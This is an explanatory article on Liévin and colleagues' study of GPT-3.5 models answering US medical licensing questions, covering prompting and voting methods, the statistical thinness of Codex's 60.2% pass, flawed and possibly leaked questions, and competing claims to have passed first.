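# Liévin, Hother and Winther's study of GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions (2022)

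## The exam questions, the models and the versions of the paper

The first version of *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, a preprint by Liévin, Hother and colleagues, is dated 17 July 2022. It covered only OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which answered 53.1% of a public set of US medical licensing questions correctly. The version of 20 December 2022 reported that a related model, Codex, got 60.2% right, just over the usual passing mark of 60%.

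A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, adding whatever its training makes likely. In 2022 it was unclear how well such programs could answer questions that require specialist knowledge and several steps of inference. The first version of the paper had three authors, all in Denmark. Valentin Liévin and Ole Winther worked at the Technical University of Denmark and the company FindZebra, and Christoffer Egeberg Hother worked in the department of clinical immunology at Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen's university hospital. The researchers tested the models on existing collections of questions, not on an official exam. The 60.2% score comes from one of these collections, MedQA. Whether it counts as a "pass" depends on how MedQA compares with the official exam.

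### The licensing exam and its passing standard

People who want to practise medicine in the US take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a licence. It dates from 1992 and all 50 state medical boards accept it, according to the USMLE (2024). The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners run it jointly. Candidates take its three parts, called Steps, at different points in their training. According to the American Medical Association's *What is the USMLE®?*, Step 1 covers the basic sciences that students learn before they start work on the wards. Step 2 CK (for "clinical knowledge") covers what a doctor needs in order to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what they need to do so alone. Step 3 also includes simulated cases, which count towards the result along with the multiple-choice questions.

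Several hundred volunteer teachers and clinicians, with a few members of the public, write and revise the USMLE's exam material each year, and at least two expert committees review every question. The USMLE keeps the material confidential, and its rules forbid even reconstructing questions from memory and sharing them.

A management committee sets the passing standard for each Step according to the level of proficiency it considers sufficient, with no quota of passes, and normally reviews the standard every three or four years. In the USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2022* (2022), the committee said it had considered recommendations from panels of outside physicians who had studied the exam's content; surveys of residency directors, medical school teachers, licensing officials and examinees; trends in results; and the precision of the scores. It raised the Step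 2 CK standard from 209 to 214, the first change since 2014. The new standard took effect about two weeks before Liévin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper. The USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) records a later increase to 218.

Those numbers are points on a three-digit scale, not percentages. According to the USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, Step 3 currently requires 200, and Step 1, which has reported only pass or fail since January 2022, has a standard equivalent to 196. The 60% figure comes from a remark in the USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* that examinees "typically must answer approximately 60 percent of items correctly" to pass. According to the same page, the required percentage varies by Step and from form to form within a Step (a form is one edition of the test, with its own questions). The program therefore converts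 each candidate's answers to the three-digit scale, as the USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* describes, and compares the converted score with the standard instead of applying a 60% cutoff.

A percentage on some other set of questions has not been through that conversion. A score of 60% overstates the test-taker's ability if those questions are easier than a typical USMLE form, and understates it if they are harder. MedQA's questions never went through the USMLE's scoring, so nobody can tell which MedQA percentage would correspond to 214. Liévin and colleagues, like others, used 60% because it was the obvious number, but it is a rule of thumb for the USMLE rather than for MedQA.

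### MedQA

Jin, Pan and colleagues built MedQA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tongji Medical College in China, and described it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). Its questions come from medical exams in the US (in English), mainland China (in simplified Chinese) and Taiwan (in traditional Chinese). Only the English part is relevant here. Its 12,723 questions are split into 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. Passing the final test takes 764 right answers.

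The dataset's builders scraped the English questions from three websites that help students prepare for the USMLE: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They described the whole collection as a mixture of real and mock exam questions, all free to read online. The USMLE's rules keep its questions confidential, so most of the English ones are probably practice questions written to resemble the exam. Because the questions are online, some of them may also be in the training data of a model trained on web text.

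MedQA also combines questions from all three USMLE Steps into a single score, whereas candidates have to pass each Step separately, as Liévin and colleagues point out in a footnote. The mixture may well lean towards the basic sciences, since two of the three web addresses that Jin and colleagues list are for Step 1 pages. MedQA has nothing like Step 3's simulated cases.

The builders made one further change that bears on the passing mark. They shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which left four. Blind guessing then gets 25% instead of 20%. Take a candidate who knows the answers to exactly half the questions and guesses at the rest:

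- with five options, the expected score is 50% + 50% × 1/5 = 60%;
- with four options, it is 50% + 50% × 1/4 = 62.5%.

Real candidates don't simply know or guess each answer, so 2.5 points is only a rough estimate of the effect. But it is much larger than the 0.2 points by which Codex exceeded the pass mark.

The questions are still hard. Of 100 development-set questions that Jin and colleagues examined, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or the like, while two asked for a single fact. In one of their examples, a 57-year-old man has weakness on his right side, a wasted forearm with weak reflexes in that arm, and an abnormal reflex in the foot. The question asks what is associated with the cause, so the answerer must first recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the motor nerves, and then recall that mutations in a gene called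 SOD1 cause some inherited cases. Liévin and colleagues also found MedQA harder than the USMLE-style questions in MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic subjects.

The systems of 2020 did badly on it. Jin and colleagues gave theirs a library of 18 medical textbooks, a search engine to find relevant passages, and a second program to read them and choose an answer. The best combination got 36.7% of the English test questions right, and the search engine alone got 36.1%. Poor search results were much of the problem. Two doctors judged that the textbooks contained enough to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions, but when doctors checked the search engine's top 25 passages, they found no useful evidence for 68 questions out of 100.

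When the first preprint appeared, the best MedQA score from this line of work was 44.6%, achieved by BioLinkBERT, a descendant of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Researchers fine-tune such models by training them further on some of the dataset's questions, then test them on the rest. The study compared this score with that of InstructGPT, which had no training on MedQA.

### Two other question sets and the human scores

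MedMCQA collects questions from Indian medical entrance exams, AIIMS and NEET PG. Like MedQA's, its questions have four options, but they average about 13 words, compared with 117 in MedQA. PubMedQA tests reading more than recall, because each question comes with the abstract of a research article. The answer is yes, no or maybe.

For comparison Liévin and colleagues used these human scores:

| Question set | Passing score | Expert score |
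|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 60% | 87% |
| MedMCQA (India) | 50% | 90% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | none | 78% |

The 87% does not come from MedQA's creators, who declined to give a human score because, they wrote, the best medical students get nearly everything right while weak ones fail. According to the abstract of the final preprint, GPT-3.5 reaches the passing score on all three datasets, but PubMedQA has no passing score, hence the blank in the last row. GPT-3.5 is instead compared there with human experts, who score 78%. "Human level" therefore means matching experts on PubMedQA but only narrowly passing MedQA, where experts score 27 points higher.

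### The two models

InstructGPT and Codex both belong to GPT-3.5, the generation of OpenAI models before GPT-4. Liévin and colleagues list each at 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI used these names for more than one model, which has caused some confusion. In this study, InstructGPT is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and Codex is code-davinci-002, which was trained on text and program code but not tuned in this way. Liévin and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a fine-tuned version of Codex.

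Codex was meant for programmers, but it accepted longer prompts (the text a user gives the model to continue), and OpenAI was offering it free in a private beta programme. Because it was free, the researchers could afford to ask for 100 answers to every question, or 127,300 answers on the MedQA test set.

### How to put an exam question to a language model

The researchers had to write a prompt whose most natural continuation would be an answer, because neither model had a special mode for taking exams. There are several ways to write such a prompt, and one of the paper's shorter questions can illustrate them. An 11-month-old baby has a fever of 39.0°C and cries constantly, but the examination and laboratory tests show nothing unusual. Five days after the fever has gone, a brief rash appears. The options are (A) roseola, (B) erythema infectiosum, (C) rubella and (D) Kawasaki disease, and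 the right answer is A.

A *direct* prompt consists of the question, the options and the start of a sentence, "among A through D, the answer is", which the model completes with a letter. The model writes nothing before the letter, so any weighing of the options has to happen inside the network.

A *chain-of-thought* prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Liévin and colleagues follow the question with a cue such as "Let's think step by step", which they took from work that Takeshi Kojima and others had published in May 2022. After the model writes a passage of reasoning, the researchers add a second cue, "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", and the model supplies the letter. The reasoning is now part of the text the model is continuing, so it can improve or worsen the choice.

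For the question about the sick baby, the researchers tried a more unusual cue that asked for a Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability for each diagnosis and adjusts it for the evidence. InstructGPT gave each disease a starting probability of 1/4. It put the likelihood of the symptoms at 3/4 under roseola, 1/2 under erythema infectiosum, 1/4 under rubella and 1/8 under Kawasaki disease. It multiplied these to get 3/16, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and picked roseola. The answer and the multiplication are correct, but nothing in the question supports equal starting probabilities, and InstructGPT gave no source for the likelihoods. It also called the products posterior probabilities without dividing them by their sum, 13/32. Doing so would have put roseola at 6/13, or about 46%, without changing the ranking. Liévin and colleagues chose to show this output because they found it remarkable,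 so it doesn't indicate the usual quality.

The prompts so far are *zero-shot*, meaning the model sees the question without any solved examples. A *five-shot* prompt puts five solved examples before the question. With direct prompting, each example is a question and its answer, and with chain of thought, each also has a written explanation between the two. The baby's case would then come sixth, and the model would tend to continue the pattern of the first five. The examples are only more text for the model to continue and do not alter the model itself, so they have to be included again with every new question.

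Few explanations were available for MedQA, so the researchers used five that people had written for an earlier Google study. These average about 42 words, much shorter than a typical MedQA question. With questions of average length, the five examples add roughly 800 words to every prompt, so Codex's capacity for longer prompts was useful.

### The versions of the paper

The paper grew over some twenty months, and its claims changed with it.

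| Date | Version | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | First preprint | InstructGPT only: zero-shot prompts and an expert review of its written reasoning |
| December 2022 | Second preprint | Codex, with five-shot prompts and up to 100 answers per question |
| September 2023 | Third preprint | Open models, among them Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon |
| December 2023 | Final preprint | The last revision before the journal article, with four authors |
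| March 2024 | Article in *Patterns* | The peer-reviewed version |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open model and run it, whereas the researchers could use OpenAI's models only through the company. The fourth author is Andreas Geert Motzfeldt, also of the Technical University of Denmark. The journal article, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* by Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), appeared in volume 5, issue 3 of *Patterns*, with the 60.2% figure still in its abstract.

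When the preprint was first posted in July 2022, the authors had only InstructGPT's results, and they described the model as below human level. The passing score came five months later, with Codex, by which time other groups were reporting high scores of their own. Because all the preprint versions share one title and one original date, someone who sees the later abstract next to that date could wrongly conclude that a language model reached the passing mark in July.

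## How the models were prompted and what they scored

To choose the wording for the July experiments, Liévin and colleagues drew up 30 prompts and tried each with InstructGPT on the same 100 questions from MedQA's development set. The cue "Let's think step by step" had worked well on general reasoning problems, but a more medical cue might suit medical questions better. One of the 30 was the direct prompt, which had no cue. The other 29 included "Let's think step by step like a doctor" and "Let's work by elimination step by step". Scores ranged from 31% to 48%, and the Bayesian cues scored lowest.

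A hundred questions are too few to rank 30 prompts. The standard error, roughly how far a score differs from its long-run value because of which questions happened to be chosen, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The researchers calculated this themselves and treated the top half of the list as reasonable candidates. They kept five cues: the original, a version that adds "like a medical expert", and the three best scorers. They ran these and the direct prompt on the 1,273 test questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia.

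| Prompt for InstructGPT | 100 trial questions | Test set | Test set with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| The same, "like a medical expert" | 43% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| Inductive reasoning | 48% | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| "Let's differentiate", like a medical expert | 47% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| "Let's derive the differential diagnosis" | 48% | 45.1% | 47.4% |

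The three cues that won the trial scored lowest of the five on the test set (without Wikipedia), so their lead had been luck. The plain cue beat the direct prompt by 1.1 points, or about 14 of the 1,273 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so this isn't good evidence that writing out the reasoning helped. It lowered scores on the other two question sets. The five cues averaged 40.4% on MedMCQA, against 44.0% for the direct prompt, and 59.9% on PubMedQA, against 73.2%.

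### Searching Wikipedia

The Wikipedia runs tested whether InstructGPT was failing for lack of facts. The researchers cut the encyclopedia into overlapping passages of 100 words and searched them with BM25, a standard search-engine formula. BM25 gives a passage points for each search word it contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, repeats of a word earn less and less, and long passages get a discount. For a question q, an answer option a and a passage d, the researchers added three such scores:

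score(q, a, d) = BM25(q, text of d) + BM25(a, text of d) + 0.5 × BM25(a, title of d)

If the option is roseola in the question about the baby with the fever and the brief rash, a passage about fever and rash from an article titled "Roseola" would score on all three terms. The researchers chose the weights by looking at the passages retrieved for a few questions. They put the retrieved text before the question, under the label "Context".

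Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised the score for direct prompting from 46.0% to 47.3% and the average score for the five reasoning cues from 46.1% to 46.4%. Liévin and colleagues took the small gains as a sign that the model lacked some knowledge and that a better search might supply it. Gains this small could also be due to chance.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

The researchers got their best July result by combining the prompts. They ran six prompts, each with and without Wikipedia, and took the most frequent of the twelve answers to each question. This vote scored 53.1%, while no single prompt had scored above 47.4%.

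Voting can do this because wrong answers tend to be spread across several options. If five of the twelve prompts lead to the right option and the other seven split three, two and two, the right option wins even though most of the answers were wrong. Voting only helps when the answers differ, and here the differences came from the prompts' wording and the added passages. A vote over the six prompts without Wikipedia passages scored 50.0%, and a vote over the six with them scored 49.3%.

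### Codex and the hundred samples

In December the researchers relied on chance to vary the answers instead. They gave Codex one prompt, with five solved examples and "Let's think step by step", and had it answer each question 100 times.

Repeating a prompt is useful only if the output varies, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, which the researchers used for all their single-answer runs, the model always adds the most probable next fragment of text. At temperature 1, it draws fragments at random according to their probabilities. For repeated prompts, the researchers used 0.5, which still varies the text but favours likelier fragments more than temperature 1 does. This amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, so two fragments with probabilities of 60% and 40% would come up about 69% and 31% of the time.

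An answer's estimated probability is its share of the samples:

p(answer | prompt) ≈ (number of samples that give the answer) / k

Here k is the number of samples, up to 100. Suppose Codex wrote 100 passages about the feverish baby, and 44 ended in roseola (the right answer), 29 in erythema infectiosum, 18 in rubella and 9 in Kawasaki disease. (These counts are invented.) Roseola gets a probability of 0.44 and wins the vote, whereas a single passage drawn at random would be right only 44% of the time. Voting can also hurt. If the counts for roseola and erythema infectiosum were swapped, the vote would be wrong, while a single passage would still have a 29% chance of being right. Voting raises the score only if the right answer is the most popular one often enough.

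Xuezhi Wang and others had proposed this method in March 2022 under the name self-consistency. The scores below are for Codex with five examples. Those for MedMCQA come from a sample of 1,000 of its validation questions.

| Codex, five examples | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 56.6% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| One chain of thought | 56.2% | 52.0% | 76.4% |
| Vote over 20 chains | 57.2% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
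| Vote over 100 chains | 60.2% | 59.7% | 78.0% |

On MedQA, Codex did as well when it had to name a letter immediately as when it first wrote out a single chain of thought. Sampling several chains and voting on the answer raised its score. The first 20 samples added one point and the next 80 added three, although one would expect the benefit of extra votes to shrink. Chance probably accounts for some of that.

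The written text may still have been useful. A vote over 100 sampled direct answers should change little, because it mostly recovers the letter that the model already rated most probable. The researchers list no such run for Codex, but they did one without examples on Vicuna 1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 41.6% with one direct answer and 41.7% with a vote over 100. The chains give the model different routes to an answer, and a vote can make use of them. The scores can't show whether those routes amount to medical reasoning.

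Two other changes since July, the switch to Codex and the use of five examples, mattered at least as much as the vote. With a direct prompt and no examples, Codex got 52.5% on MedQA, against 46.0% for InstructGPT, and so came close to the twelve-prompt vote with a single answer. The five examples added 4.1 points to Codex's direct score and made its written reasoning less terse and repetitive. Without examples, adding Wikipedia text left Codex's direct score at 52.5% and lowered its score with "Let's think step by step" from 52.9% to 47.2%.

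The pass on MedMCQA was clearer than the one on PubMedQA. On MedMCQA's official test set, for which the researchers had to submit their answers, the vote over 100 chains scored 62.7%, far above the passing score of 50%. For PubMedQA, the detailed table shows that the 78.2% in the abstract came from 20 samples and that 100 samples gave 78.0%, equal to the expert score. The test has 500 questions, so the two results differ by one question.

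### Calibration

The vote shares can also serve as a measure of confidence. If Codex is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that win with about 70% of the votes should be right. The researchers plotted the vote shares against how often the answers were right and judged Codex "overall calibrated", with a worse match on PubMedQA. They give no single figure for the calibration error.

Codex gets two questions in five wrong, so the share of runs that give each answer may be more useful than its overall score. A doctor or student has reason to trust an answer that wins by 95 to 5 more than one that wins by 40 to 35. Getting these shares takes a hundred runs per question. A single run doesn't include them, and its reasoning can be worded just as confidently whether or not the other 99 runs reach the same answer.

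### The open models

In 2023 the researchers repeated the experiment on open models, with a budget of 2,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. With five examples and one chain of thought, most did much worse than Codex on MedQA. Falcon's 40-billion-parameter model scored 40.3%, the largest Guanaco scored 49.9%, and Vicuna 1.5, with 13 billion parameters, scored 50.8%.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 57.4% with one chain of thought and 62.5% with a vote over 50 chains, which beat Codex with fewer than half the parameters. Voting also raised the 13-billion-parameter version from 40.0% to 46.7% and the 7-billion-parameter version from 34.1% to 37.6%. It didn't help Vicuna 1.5, which went from 50.8% to 50.4%.

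Meta's conversation-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 43.4% with five examples and one chain, 14 points below the untuned version of the same size. Codex, which also lacked such tuning, had beaten InstructGPT. Liévin and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to follow instructions may weaken its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. But the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, also a tuned model, beat the untuned Llama 2 of the same size by almost 11 points, so the kind of tuning must matter as well.

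### A margin of two questions

On 1,273 questions, 60.2% means 766 right answers. The passing mark requires 764. Three more mistakes would have put Codex below it.

The standard error is √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,273), or about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57.5% to 62.9%, with the 60% passing mark near the middle. A model with a long-run accuracy of 59% would still get the 764 correct answers needed to pass on about one test in four. Llama 2 passed by more, about 32 questions, but its interval (59.8% to 65.2%) also just includes 60%.

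The interval accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not in how the answers were sampled. Another 100 samples per question at temperature 0.5 would change some of the close votes, and a net loss of three correct answers would put the score below 60%. The 60.2% is also the highest of eight Codex scores on the same test questions, and the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, slightly too high. This effect is probably small, since the researchers had good reason to expect the vote with the most samples to do best.

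Codex performed at about the passing mark. Its true accuracy was well above the 53.1% from July, but the data can't show whether it was above or below the passing mark.

### Flawed questions

These scores depend on MedQA's answer key, which is wrong for some questions. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had at least three US physicians answer every question in the test set, check the official answer and note any missing information. The Google researchers then drew committees of three from these physicians and counted a question as flawed if the committee was unanimous. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. These total 7.4%, or about 94 questions, which is 47 times Codex's margin.

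Other reviewers have found the same kinds of fault. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a practising physician read samples from MedQA and three other sets. One of the MedQA questions the physician judged unanswerable is about a 23-year-old woman who is embarrassed about the appearance of her nails. Medical students who cleaned the questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a MedQA case of a 60-year-old man with a rare dermatitis because the question depended on information it didn't provide.

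The flaws probably cost Codex points. If the 94 questions are removed, 1,179 remain, and the result depends on how many of the 94 Codex had answered in line with the key:

- with 25%, the rate for blind guessing, its score on the rest would be about 63%;
- with half, it would be about 61%;
- with 59 or more of the 94, it would fall below 60%.

In the last case Codex would have done better on the flawed questions than on the sound ones, which is unlikely. Google's own model, Med-Gemini, did worse on the flawed questions, and its score rose from 91.1% to 91.8% when Saab and colleagues removed them. Codex would therefore probably pass by a slightly wider margin on a cleaned test set. That would also be a fairer comparison, since committees review the questions on the official exam. But the number of questions removed depends on how a flaw is defined. The Google researchers discarded up to 20.9%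 of the questions when they required only a majority of the committee instead of unanimity.

### Leaked questions

Codex's training data may have included some of MedQA's online questions and their answers, which would have inflated its score. Liévin and colleagues call such contamination a valid concern for both open and closed models. OpenAI has not published Codex's training data, so outsiders can't search it for the questions.

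Very little leakage would be enough to account for Codex's pass. If Codex answered six questions correctly only because it remembered them, its score without them would be 760 out of 1,267, just under the 60% pass mark. If it remembered 64 questions, or 5% of the test set, its score on the rest would be 58.1%.

Codex hadn't memorised the whole set, or it would have scored far more than 60%. A side experiment offers a little more evidence against memorisation. To study InstructGPT's bias towards certain answer letters, the researchers shuffled the options and ran the test again. The direct score went from 46.0% to 46.5%, and the score with "Let's think step by step" from 47.1% to 45.3%. A model that had learned many of the answers as letters should have lost more. But shuffling wouldn't expose a model that remembered the wording of the right option, and the experiment used InstructGPT rather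 than Codex. Partial leakage remains possible, and it could easily be larger than a margin of two questions.

### Repeating the run

Rerunning the Codex experiment would have been the simplest check, but OpenAI withdrew the model three months after the December preprint. A user copied the company's notice into its forum under the title *Who is still using Codex?* The notice listed code-davinci-002 among the affected models and gave 23 March 2023 as the end date. Customers had three days' warning, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. The newsletter found 96 papers with "Codex" in the abstract and argued that a replication can't use a newer model instead, because a different result could come from the model or from a mistake in the original work.

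After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex, though only "for a limited period of time", as AI Snake Oil reported. The model was still in service on 2 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure. OpenAI later set 4 January 2024 as the date it would turn Codex off, and a list that a customer posted in the forum thread *PSA* gives the same date for InstructGPT. Customers who already had either model running on Microsoft's cloud could use it until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. When *Patterns* published the article in March 2024, those customers were probably the only outsiders who could still have repeated the main experiments.

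The researchers published their code and a collection of the models' written answers, also available through ThoughtSource, a public library of models' written reasoning. For any question whose sampled answers are in the collection, readers can recount the votes, compare the vote shares with the answer key, or see how dropping a flawed question changes the results. But they can't use these outputs to find out how Codex would have done with another 100 samples, with shuffled options, or on new questions it could not have seen. Anyone with the hardware can still run all three tests on Llama 2.

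## Who first reached the passing mark, and how scores rose afterwards

In the second half of December 2022, three groups reported that a language model had reached the passing mark on US licensing questions. On 20 December, Liévin and colleagues posted a score of 60.2% for Codex. The same day, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, by Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, reported that ChatGPT had passed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot also from the GPT-3.5 generation, about three weeks earlier. Later that month, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

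| Date | Model | Question set | Score | Claim at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2022 | InstructGPT | MedQA | 53.1% | Below human level |
| 20 December 2022 | Codex | MedQA | 60.2% | Just over the passing mark |
| 20 December 2022 | ChatGPT | 305 official sample questions | 36.1% to 68.0%, depending on the Step, the format and the counting | First to reach the passing mark |
| Late December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | MedQA | 67.6% | More than 17 points above the previous best |

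Another ChatGPT preprint, by Aidan Gilson and others, followed on 26 December.

Judging by dates alone, Codex and ChatGPT reached the passing mark at about the same time. medRxiv received Kung and colleagues' ChatGPT paper on 19 December and accepted it the next day. The Danish researchers were still revising theirs on 16 December, the date their reference list gives for a visit to a web page about a rival model. Neither group is likely to have known of the other's result, so Kung and colleagues had no reason to doubt that theirs was "the first experiment to reach this benchmark".

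They used the July preprint as a baseline. GPT-3, they wrote, had achieved 46% "with zero prompting", which rose to 50% "with further model training". The 46% is InstructGPT's score with the direct prompt. The 50% has no citation of its own, but it matches the preprint's score from a vote over six prompts without Wikipedia, which involved no training. They didn't mention the preprint's best score, 53.1%. They also placed Jin and colleagues' 36.7% "merely months prior", although it dates from 2020. These slips made the jump to ChatGPT look larger and more sudden than it was.

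### ChatGPT's unclear answers

Kung and colleagues started from 376 sample questions that the USMLE released in June 2022. They removed those with images or graphs, which left 93 for Step 1, 99 for Step 2 CK and 113 for Step 3. In some ways this is a better test than MedQA, because the questions are official, sorted by Step, and newer than ChatGPT's training data, which according to the researchers ended before 2022. In random checks, they found no answers or explanations that Google had indexed before then.

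The researchers asked ChatGPT each question without answer options, with the options, and with the options plus an instruction to justify each choice. Physicians then judged every reply accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. In the table below, the first figure excludes indeterminate replies from the total, and the second includes them but gives them no credit.

| Form of the question | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
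|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 68.0% / 42.9% | 58.3% / 51.4% | 62.4% / 55.7% |
| Multiple choice | 55.1% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 60.9% / 54.9% |
| Multiple choice with justification | 62.3% / 40.3% | 51.9% / 48.6% | 64.6% / 59.8% |

None of ChatGPT's nine scores reaches 60% if indeterminate replies are counted in the total. Five do if those replies are excluded, but ChatGPT still doesn't pass Step 2 CK in any of the three forms, and a real candidate has to pass every Step. With about 100 questions per Step, the standard error is around 5 points, so a score of 59.1% is not evidence of a fail either. The abstract's description of ChatGPT as "at or near the passing threshold" is fairer than the discussion's "comfortably within the passing range".

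The plain multiple-choice form is the closest to what candidates see. On Step 1, the gap between 55.1% and 36.1% implies that about a third of ChatGPT's replies were indeterminate. The lower figure is closer to an exam score, because questions a candidate answers unclearly still count towards the total. It is a little low, though, because a candidate in doubt would guess. With five options per question, guessing on the unclear third would add about 7 points and bring ChatGPT to 43%.

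MedQA mixes the Steps, so comparing ChatGPT with Codex requires pooling ChatGPT's results across them. On plain multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT's pooled score is about 50% if indeterminate replies are included in the total and about 59% if they are excluded. Codex could not give an indeterminate reply in the same sense, because its prompt forced it to name a letter. It also had five solved examples and 100 attempts at each question, whereas ChatGPT had no examples and answered each form of a question in a fresh conversation. With no examples and a single attempt, Codex scored about 53% on MedQA. The two models may well have been equally good at this kind of question, with the different procedures putting Codex above 60% and ChatGPT below it.

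### Google's claim to be first

Flan-PaLM passed much more clearly, scoring 67.6%, or about 861 right answers out of 1,273, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 70%. Singhal and colleagues got this score from a vote over 11 chains of thought. With five examples and one answer per question, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3%, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. That is one or two more right answers than Codex got with 100 chains. Flan-PaLM still scored 62.0% on the version of MedQA that keeps all five options, where guessing helps less.

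Flan-PaLM's scores rose sharply with model size. With five examples, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 35.4% and the 62-billion version 46.1%. Like the Danish group, the researchers found that agreement among the chains of reasoning was a useful sign of confidence. When they sampled 41 chains per question and withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%.

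Singhal and colleagues named the Danish preprint as one of the two closest precedents for their work, but they described only its experiments with InstructGPT. They gave the previous best score on MedQA as 50.3%, achieved by PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Their list of leading results includes neither InstructGPT nor Codex.

Leaving out the 60.2% is easy to excuse because that result was only days old. Leaving out the 53.1% is harder to excuse, since it had been public since July in a preprint they cited. Flan-PaLM's 67.6% also came from a vote, so the fact that the 53.1% came from a vote over twelve prompts is a weak reason to exclude it. The improvement would have been 14.5 points over the 53.1%, or 7.4 over the 60.2%, instead of 17.3.

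The omission persisted in the follow-up paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) wrote in the abstract that Med-PaLM "was the first model to exceed a 'passing' score" on questions of this type, with 67.2% on MedQA, but in the introduction they credited Flan-PaLM. Their review of earlier work listed GPT-3.5's 60.2% on MedQA, citing the Danish preprint, just before Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. They therefore knew of an earlier score above 60%, and they gave no reason for discounting it. They could have argued that a margin of two questions is too small to count. That would make Flan-PaLM the first model to pass MedQA clearly, which is a defensible claim but narrower than theirs.

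Flan-PaLM passed MedQA with 67.6% but gave poor answers to the sort of health questions that people type into a search engine. A panel of clinicians judged only 61.9% of its answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. They rated 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers as potentially harmful, against 6.5% of the clinicians'. To improve the answers, Google's researchers made Med-PaLM, which is Flan-PaLM with a short numerical prefix that the model processes before each prompt. They trained the prefix on 40 example answers from clinicians and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The share of answers in line with consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share rated potentially harmful fell to 5.8%.

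### An easier test, passed a year earlier

If any USMLE-style test counts, DeepMind's Gopher reached the passing mark before all three groups did. The professional medicine part of the MMLU benchmark has 272 test questions, which have four options like MedQA's and are nearly as long. Reaching 60% takes 164 right answers. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind presented in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) in December 2021, scored 64.0%, or 174 right answers. The figure appears in a table in *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on Meta's models, which also gives 36.0% for the original GPT-3.

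The standard error on 272 questions is about 3 points, so Gopher's pass could be luck. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), scored 75.4%, which is too far above the passing mark to be luck. It dates from March 2022, four months before the first Danish preprint. Its result is easy to overlook, though, because professional medicine is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects and takes up one row of a long table.

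These questions are easier than MedQA's. With five examples and a direct prompt, Codex scored 70.1% on them and 56.6% on MedQA, a gap of 13.5 points. Flan-PaLM scored 83.5% and 67.6%, a gap of almost 16 points. If the gap was similar for Chinchilla and Gopher, Chinchilla would have scored between about 59% and 62% on MedQA, and Gopher around 50%. So a model that could roughly match Codex's December score may have existed before the Danish researchers ran their first experiment. The estimate is too rough to tell whether Chinchilla would have passed.

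The models' training data may also have included a larger share of the MMLU questions than of MedQA's. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues searched the training text of PaLM 2, a later Google model, for questions that appeared in full or shared at least 512 consecutive characters with it. They found 29% of MMLU's professional medicine questions and 0.9% of MedQA's. The medical version of PaLM 2 scored slightly higher on the professional medicine questions they found (92.4%) than on the others (89.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. Gopher and Chinchilla had different training data, so these findings are only a reason for caution about their scores.

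Which model passed first therefore depends on the test. Chinchilla clearly passed the easier set by March 2022, and Gopher probably passed it earlier. Of these models, Codex was the first to score above 60% on MedQA, by a matter of days, and Flan-PaLM was the first to do so by a margin that chance can't easily explain. ChatGPT could be called first only on the official sample questions, and then only for some Steps and only if unclear replies are excluded.

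### MedQA scores since 2023

The passing mark stopped being a useful target within three months.

| Results released | Model | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Codex | 60.2% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% |
| 20 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 81.4% |
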